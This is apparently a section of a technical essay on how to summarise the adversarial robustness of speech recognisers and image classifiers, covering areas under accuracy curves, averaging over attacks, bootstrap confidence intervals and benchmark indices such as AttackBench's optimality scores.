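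There are reasons to use either axis. Hearing responds more to ratios than to absolute differences, which favors decibels for audio, and most published SNR sweeps already use evenly spaced decibel values. However, a classifier's area equals its mean smallest perturbation only on the linear axis. On a log axis, the average measures the mean of log dᵢ, with each dᵢ clipped to the range.

### Averages and attackers

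McCoppin and colleagues start from a general definition of robustness as expected performance when the size of the perturbation is random:

$$R=\int a(\epsilon)\,p(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon$$

Here p gives the probability of each budget. The normalised area is the special case in which every budget between 0 and ε_max is equally likely. Over the codec study's range, half of all attacks would then have a budget above 0.01 and one in twenty would have a budget below 0.001. Computing the area on a log axis instead makes a budget between 0.0001 and 0.001 as likely as one between 0.001 and 0.01.

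This is a poor description of an attacker, who has no reason to pick a strength at random, though it may be a fair description of background noise, which varies in loudness. If people would notice anything above 0.005, a sensible attacker uses the full 0.005, where Whisper's WER is 77%. The average up to 0.005 is only 50% because it includes weaker attacks the attacker wouldn't choose.

An average makes more sense if p describes the evaluator's uncertainty about the limit. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is an 80% chance that listeners would notice anything above 0.001 and a 20% chance that they would tolerate up to 0.005. Whisper's expected WER is then 0.8 × 38.5% + 0.2 × 76.8%, or 46%. The attacker still uses the largest perturbation allowed in each case. Few papers that report an area justify their weights this way.

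For a decision about a particular use, accuracy at the largest plausible attack budget is usually more relevant than the area under the curve. The area is more useful for comparing many models whose eventual uses are unknown, and even then it is most useful when shown with the curve.

### Averaging over attacks

Many studies run more than one attack, and averaging the results is a mistake if the aim is to estimate the worst case. In this invented example, two attacks search for the smallest perturbation, up to a size of 0.004, that fools a classifier on each of four recordings. "None" means that the attack found no error in that range, so the distance counts as 0.004.

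| Recording | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | none | 0.001 |
| 2 | none | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 0.003 | none | 0.003 |
| **Average accuracy** | **62.5%** | **75%** | **43.8%** |

Average accuracy is 68.8% when the two attacks are averaged and 62.5% when only the stronger attack is reported. But an attacker can run both and use whichever works on each recording, which lowers average accuracy to 43.8%. The weaker attack succeeded on recording 2, where the attack that was stronger overall failed.

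Averaging also lets evaluators raise the score by adding weak attacks. A third attack that never succeeds would raise the mean over attacks from 68.8% to 79.2% but leave the per-recording result at 43.8%. *ARB4WM* averages a single-step attack with a ten-step attack in this way. If the single-step attack is usually weaker, the average makes the agents look more robust than the ten-step attack alone would.

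Scionis and colleagues take the smallest distance that any attack finds on each input and use the resulting curve as the reference for judging each attack. This works best when the attacks differ. Liang and colleagues found that changing the loss, the distance measure or the search method changes the pattern of the perturbation, such as whether it is spread out or concentrated. They recommend combining attacks that produce as many different patterns as possible. In audio, one could pair an L∞ attack that spreads noise over the whole recording with one that puts most of its energy into a few loud moments, as long as both stay within the same budget.

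For WER, the area should likewise come from each recording's highest WER across the attacks, not from the attack with the highest average.

### A confidence interval for the area

A different sample of recordings would give a different area. The bootstrap estimates this variation by resampling the recordings already tested. Prescott and colleagues used it for individual budgets. At ε = 0.001, the 95% interval was 38.5 ± 5.2 points for Whisper's WER and 10.1 ± 0.7 points for wav2vec 2.0's.

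Intervals for single budgets can't simply be combined into one for the area, because the same recordings appear at every budget. A mumbled recording that scores poorly at 0.005 will probably score poorly at 0.01 too. Suppose the margin were 3 points at all six of the codec study's budgets. With the linear weights, the margin for the area would be 1.6 points if the errors at different budgets were independent and 3 points if they were perfectly correlated. Treating them as independent could therefore make the interval about half as wide as it should be.

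The solution is to resample whole recordings, each with its results at every budget:

1. Store the result for each recording at each budget, after taking the worst result over attacks and carrying errors forward from smaller budgets.
2. Draw N recordings at random with replacement, where N is the number tested. Some will appear several times and others not at all.
3. Compute the curve and its area from this sample, using the same budgets and weights as before.
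4. Repeat a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the areas is the confidence interval.

There is a shortcut when every recording counts equally. If wₖ is the weight of budget k and mᵢₖ is the result for recording i at that budget, then each recording has its own area,

$$A_i=\sum_{k=0}^{K} w_k\,m_{ik}$$

and the model's area is the mean of these. The evaluator can resample the N values of Aᵢ without rebuilding the curve. For a classifier and a minimum-norm attack, Aᵢ is just min(dᵢ, ε_max)/ε_max. In the five-recording example, these values are 0, 0.08, 0.24, 0.6 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.41. With 500 recordings and the same spread, the 95% margin would be about 3.6 points.

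If the study computes WER over all words pooled, each bootstrap sample has to add up the errors and the reference words separately before dividing. If a speaker contributes several recordings, resampling speakers is safer than resampling individual recordings, since results for the same voice tend to be correlated.

Very long transcripts can also make the interval unstable. When Prescott and colleagues protected Whisper with MP3 compression and attacked it with their identity attack, the margin was 2.3 points at ε = 0.005 and 17.2 points at 0.01, where the average WER passed 100%. A few very long transcripts probably explain the jump. Any one recording is missing from about 37% of bootstrap samples, so an area that depends on a single such transcript will vary widely between samples. Capping each recording's WER at 100% makes the interval much more stable.

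To compare two models, the evaluator should draw the same recordings for both and compute the difference between their areas each time. Recordings that are hard for one model are often hard for the other, so using the same sample cancels much of the shared variation. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, the ranking probably doesn't depend on which recordings were in the test. The ranking could still depend on the range, since models A and B would change places between 0.002 and 0.004 however many recordings the evaluator tested.

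## Benchmarks that average or rank models across budgets

Ranking many models by one number requires choosing one range of budgets, one set of weights and one set of attacks for all of them. Three published evaluations chose differently. A speech recognition benchmark takes an unweighted mean over four SNRs, a study of auditory networks used a mean over budgets to choose a setting, and a 2026 ranking of image classifiers uses areas under curves.

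### A plain mean over four signal-to-noise ratios

*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) tested English and Spanish speech recognisers under 114 difficult conditions. A March 2024 draft had 69 conditions, and the conference version (Shah, Solans Noguero and colleagues, 2025) kept the 114. The recognisers are now old, but the averaging rules are still instructive.

Most of the conditions are ordinary, such as background noise, echo and accents, but two are adversarial. The first is untargeted PGD with an L2 limit, which computes a separate perturbation for each recording. The second searches for a single perturbation that disrupts transcription of every recording. Both use budgets of 40, 30, 20 and 10 dB. A condition's score is how many points it raises the WER above its level on clean speech.

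Before averaging over the ordinary conditions, Shah and colleagues divide each rise in WER by a measure of how much the condition degrades the audio. They compute this measure from two automatic speech-quality scores, PESQ and DNSMOS, rescaled to a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 25. Its value is 52.4 for the mildest white noise and 100.9 for the loudest, so the same rise in WER counts almost twice as much under the mildest noise as under the loudest. The divisor is the same for every recogniser because they all receive equally degraded audio.

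Attacks generate different perturbations for each recogniser, so dividing the rise in WER by the audio degradation can give a misleading comparison. Suppose PGD at 20 dB raises the WER of two recognisers by 40 points each, but the audio degradation is 50 for the first and 80 for the second. Division would give 0.8 and 0.5, making the second recogniser look much more robust, although both did equally badly at the same budget. Shah and colleagues therefore don't divide the adversarial scores by audio degradation.

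A recogniser arguably deserves credit if only ugly-sounding perturbations defeat it, but an attack designed to be inaudible tests this better than PGD with an SNR limit. PGD of this kind isn't designed to sound good, so the quality of its output reveals little about what a careful attacker could achieve. Shah and Raj (2024), in *Revisiting Acoustic Features for Robust ASR*, ran Qin and colleagues' masking attack on ten recordings. Its average SNR was 21.3 dB against a recogniser with the usual log-mel spectrogram input, but only 8.6 dB against one whose input imitates the way neighbouring frequencies suppress each other in hearing.

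Division can also change a ranking under ordinary conditions. On TED talks, Shah and Raj found that WER rose by 28.9 points for the log-mel recogniser and by 29.4 points for one with a different set of frequency filters. After division, the scores were 0.49 and 0.48, which would reverse their order on a leaderboard even though both differences are tiny.

### What the mean combines

The benchmark's adversarial score is a plain mean over budgets, datasets and the two attacks. This weights the budgets roughly as an area under the curve on a decibel axis would. An area on a linear axis over the same range would put 82% of the weight on the two loudest budgets, compared with 50% for the plain mean, because a 10 dB perturbation has about 32 times the norm of a 40 dB one.

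Averaging over datasets and attacks matters at least as much. These are the rises in WER, in points, for two of the English recognisers:

| Attack and dataset | Whisper Large | wav2vec 2.0 Large |
|---|---|---|
| Separate perturbations, LibriSpeech | 43.6 | 44.3 |
| Separate perturbations, TED talks | 63.6 | 17.9 |
| Shared perturbation, LibriSpeech | 3.4 | 29.0 |
| Shared perturbation, TED talks | 9.0 | 4.2 |
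| **Mean** | **29.9** | **23.8** |

wav2vec 2.0 Large has the best mean of the nine English recognisers in the main results. But on LibriSpeech it did worse than Whisper under both attacks, so its lead over Whisper comes entirely from the TED talks. It was also the worst of the nine under the shared perturbation and the best under separate ones. Part of its success may reflect a weak search, because PGD used each recogniser's own training loss, which was also the weaker choice on WavLM. Shah and colleagues don't give the number of steps.

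The shared perturbation is worth testing because some attackers can't tailor their noise to each recording. Averaging its results with those from separate perturbations for each recording is harder to justify. Shah and colleagues scale the shared perturbation to the stated SNR, so it also fits the budget for separate perturbations, and an attacker who can compute those could use it too. For that attacker, the evaluator should take whichever result is worse for the model on each recording.

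Subtracting the clean WER, like dividing by clean accuracy, also creates a problem because a recogniser that starts with many errors has fewer correct words to lose. On Spanish, a small wav2vec 2.0 model had the lowest rise in WER under separate perturbations, at 33.8 points, compared with 53.8 for MMS. But its clean WER was 25.7%, compared with 15.7% for MMS. Adding these back gives attacked WERs of 59.5% and 69.5%, which cuts the small model's lead over MMS from 20 points to 10.

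Shah and Raj later used the same benchmark but plotted the PGD results at each SNR. The recogniser with the hearing-inspired input had the smallest rise at every SNR and the log-mel one had the largest, so the order of those two doesn't depend on how the SNRs are weighted, which a mean alone couldn't have shown.

### Choosing a noise level by the mean

In *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) instead used an average to choose how much noise to add to their networks for the most protection against attack. They trained the networks to recognise the word in the middle of a two-second clip, out of 793 possible words. They added random noise with a standard deviation of σ to the output of each network's first stage, which imitates the ear.

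They tried six values of σ: 0, 0.03125, 0.0625, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. The attack was L∞ PGD with 32 steps of ε/5, and it averaged eight gradients at each step to allow for the noise. They measured accuracy on 100 clips at several budgets, which they plot but don't list in the text. Accuracy at ε = 0.001, about 40 dB below the speech, and mean accuracy over all the budgets were both highest at σ = 0.125.

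The agreement supports this choice of σ, but it is only weak evidence for averaging. The two criteria aren't independent, because they use the same networks and the same attack, and the mean presumably includes the result at 0.001. Each nonzero σ is also double the one before, so the criteria could peak at somewhat different values between 0.0625 and 0.25 and still select the same σ. With 100 clips, an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 5 points, although Dapello and colleagues repeated the test on five sets of clips.

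More importantly, the best noise level can depend on the budget. In image networks from the same study, more noise lowered clean accuracy, while accuracy under attack rose and then fell. Here are invented accuracies with that pattern:

| ε | σ = 0.0625 | σ = 0.125 | σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 92% | 82% | 66% |
| 0.0002 | 91% | 81% | 66% |
| 0.0005 | 90% | 80% | 65% |
| 0.001 | 35% | 45% | 40% |
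| 0.002 | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| 0.003 | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| 0.004 | 0% | 2% | 8% |
| **Mean, 0.0005 to 0.002** | 43.3% | **46.7%** | 43.3% |
| **Mean, 0.0001 to 0.002** | **62.6%** | 60.6% | 52.4% |
| **Mean, 0.0005 to 0.004** | 26.0% | 29.4% | **30.6%** |

The middle noise level is best at ε = 0.001 and also when results are averaged over the three central budgets. Adding two smaller budgets to the average makes the lowest noise level best, and adding two larger ones makes the highest best. An evaluator who happened to test only the three central budgets would therefore find the same agreement between the single-budget result and the average that Dapello and colleagues found.

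### Scoring an attack against a pool

Neither average accounts for the errors that the attack missed. AttackBench tries to measure how much each attack misses by comparing it with the best result from many attacks. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of 102 attacks on nine classifiers. Even two versions of one attack can score very differently. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% with one library's code and 26% with another's.

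In 2026, Scionis and colleagues extended this approach to 30 image classifiers, but no audio models. Twenty of the classifiers are for CIFAR-10 and ten are for ImageNet, a set of larger photographs. Nearly all of them use adversarial training or another defence. Scionis and colleagues used 1,000 images for each classifier and norm.

Their pool contains seven minimum-norm attacks, with random restarts and targeted runs. The smallest perturbation that any of them finds on each image gives the pool's curve. Let ε_min be the budget at which this curve reaches zero. The area for attack j is then

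$$S_j=\int_0^{\epsilon_{\min}} a_j(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon$$

where a_j is the accuracy that the attack leaves. A smaller area means a stronger attack. The raw area also depends on the model's clean accuracy, so the Attack Optimality Index measures how much area the attack removes, as a share of what the whole pool removes:

$$\mathrm{AOI}_j=\frac{a(0)\,\epsilon_{\min}-S_j}{a(0)\,\epsilon_{\min}-S_*}$$

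Here a(0) is clean accuracy and S* is the area under the pool's curve. The product a(0)ε_min is the area that would remain if no attack worked.

For example, in the four recordings from the previous section, the smallest perturbations from either attack were 0.001, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003, so ε_min is 0.003. Clean accuracy is 100%, which makes the starting area 0.003. The first attack reduces the area to 0.00225, the second to 0.0025, and the two together to 0.00175. The first attack therefore scores 0.00075/0.00125, or 60% of the reduction the two achieve together, and the second scores 40%.

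Running the full pool takes a lot of computation, so Scionis and colleagues built combinations of runs that need less. A greedy search repeatedly adds whichever run improves the index most per query, where a query is one forward or backward pass. They chose the combinations on 17 classifiers and tested them on the other 13. With 12,000 queries per image, the average index on those 13 was 98.9% under L1 (the sum of the absolute changes) and 99.6% under both L2 and L∞.

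These scores are relative to the pool, so they don't show that the attacks are within 1% of the worst case. AutoAttack, which isn't in the pool, found more errors than the 12,000-query combination on eight of the 13 classifiers at the usual L∞ budget, though the average difference was only 0.2 points. Over the whole curve, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack on ten of the 13. But Scionis and colleagues had to draw AutoAttack's curve by joining its results at ten budgets with straight lines, which could explain some differences of a few tenths of a point.

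### The Defense Optimality Index

To rank the classifiers themselves, Scionis and colleagues turn the comparison around. Let dᵢ(f) be the smallest perturbation that the attacks find against classifier f on image i. The best distance that any classifier in the set achieves on that image is

$$d_i^{\mathrm{def}}=\max_{f}\ d_i(f)$$

These distances describe an imaginary classifier that is as robust on every image as the best real one. If a_def is its accuracy curve and ε_def is the budget at which that curve reaches zero, the Defense Optimality Index is

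$$\mathrm{DOI}(f)=\frac{\int_0^{\epsilon_{\mathrm{def}}}a_f(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon}{\int_0^{\epsilon_{\mathrm{def}}}a_{\mathrm{def}}(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon}=\frac{\sum_i d_i(f)}{\sum_i d_i^{\mathrm{def}}}$$

The second form follows because the area under a classifier's curve is its mean distance, and no distance lies beyond ε_def. The denominator is the same for all classifiers, so the index gives the same ranking as the mean smallest perturbation.

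This makes the index sensitive to inputs that are very hard to attack. Suppose classifier A has distances of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.006 on three images, and B has 0.002, 0.003 and 0.002. The best distances add up to 0.011, so A scores 82% and B scores 64%. A leads because of the third image, but at a budget of 0.0015 it gets only two images right, while B gets all three.

Rankings of real models change too. One CIFAR-10 classifier, trained against L1 perturbations, ranks 14th of 20 at the usual L2 budget but third by the index. On ImageNet, the classifier that leads by one image in 1,000 at the usual L∞ budget ranks fourth by the index.

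### Many changes of rank, few crossings

Scionis and colleagues also ranked the classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack at ten budgets. As the budget changed, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers moved at least five places under L2, and all ten ImageNet classifiers moved at least two under L∞. But they show only two pairs of classifiers whose curves cross beyond the usual budget, and they describe one of these as the only such case under L∞.

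These findings can both be true, despite seeming to conflict, because the rankings cover the whole range of budgets, including those below the usual one, where any number of curves may cross. When two curves cross, the two classifiers swap places, so each moves by one. Moving ten classifiers at least two places each therefore takes at least ten crossings, and moving 17 at least five places each takes at least 43.

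There must also be more crossings beyond the usual budget than the paper shows. In its L∞ example, the two ImageNet classifiers score 54.1% and 45.3% at that budget, and four others score somewhere in between. For the outer two to change places, each of those four must cross at least one of them, so at least five pairs cross rather than one. In the L2 example, nine classifiers lie between the pair, which implies at least nine further crossings. Perhaps Scionis and colleagues counted only the most obvious reversals.

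Changes in rank can also make small changes in accuracy look large. The top four ImageNet classifiers are less than three points apart at the usual L∞ budget, and with 1,000 images the 95% margin of error for each one's accuracy is about three points. A few images could move a classifier two places. At very large budgets, where almost every classifier fails, a rank may depend on a handful of images. Counting the pairs of classifiers that switch order by more than the margin of error would be more informative.

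The index ranks classifiers by averaging over these reversals, so it doesn't show which one is better at a particular budget. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge this and advise users to consider which part of the curve matters to them. MultiRobustBench, which tests CIFAR-10 classifiers on nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths, publishes separate leaderboards for average and worst-case performance, so readers can at least see where the two differ.

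### How the pools affect the index

Adding a classifier to the set can change all the existing classifiers' scores but not their order. If a third classifier in the earlier example had a distance of 0.01 on every image, A's score would fall from 82% to 30% and B's from 64% to 23%. Scores from different sets of classifiers are therefore not comparable, which is why Scionis and colleagues published a fixed set.

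A classifier that only appears robust is a bigger problem. The pool contains only gradient-based attacks, so a defence that hides its gradients could have very large measured distances. It would then rank near the top and lower the other models' scores.

Changing the attacks can change how the classifiers rank. Under the L0 norm, which counts how many values change, one classifier's index fell from 60.3% to 56.8% as the attack grew from 4,000 to 12,000 queries, while another's rose from 59.8% to 63.4% and overtook it. A longer search never increases a distance, so the second classifier can't have become more robust; its score rose because the best distances in the set shrank by a larger proportion than its own. Most of the other rankings barely changed, but that could also happen if extra queries from the same pool repeatedly failed to find the same errors.

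Scionis and colleagues suggest a shortcut for testing a new classifier. They would reject it if its curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an older classifier's curve after 12,000, because further queries can only lower the new curve. This saves two thirds of the queries, but the older curve is also an upper bound, and a stronger attack might lower it below the new one.

### What audio would need

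The index would carry over most easily to sound classifiers, which give one label per recording. The first change would be to divide each L2 distance by the recording's own norm, so that long or loud clips don't get more weight:

$$d_i=\frac{\|\delta_i\|_2}{\|x_i\|_2}=10^{-\mathrm{SNR}_i/20}$$

Complete silence has a distance of 1, which is a natural upper limit unless the model gives silence the recording's correct label.

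The range would still need a cap. A recording that breaks only at 10 dB has a distance of 0.32, ten times that of one that breaks at 30 dB, so uncapped scores would mostly reflect noise that anyone could hear. If 20 dB is the loudest perturbation of interest, the evaluator can replace every distance above 0.1 with 0.1. The index would then depend on a chosen budget, but readers could see and question that choice.

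Few minimum-norm attacks exist for audio, but an evaluator can adapt a fixed-budget attack such as PGD by binary search over the budget, as Dong and colleagues did. With 100 steps per attempt and two queries per step, ten attempts take 2,000 queries per recording, not counting restarts. Attacking a randomised defence would multiply the query count by the number of gradients averaged at each step. The pool of attacks would also need gradient-free attacks, and adaptive attacks for systems that contain a codec or another obstacle to gradients.

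Speech recognisers would also need a WER threshold that defines failure. Every model must be tested on the same recordings, because the denominator uses the best distance for each recording. This is easy for English speech recognisers but harder for speaker recognisers that recognise different sets of voices. It also means that a Polish recogniser and a Portuguese one can't be ranked together.
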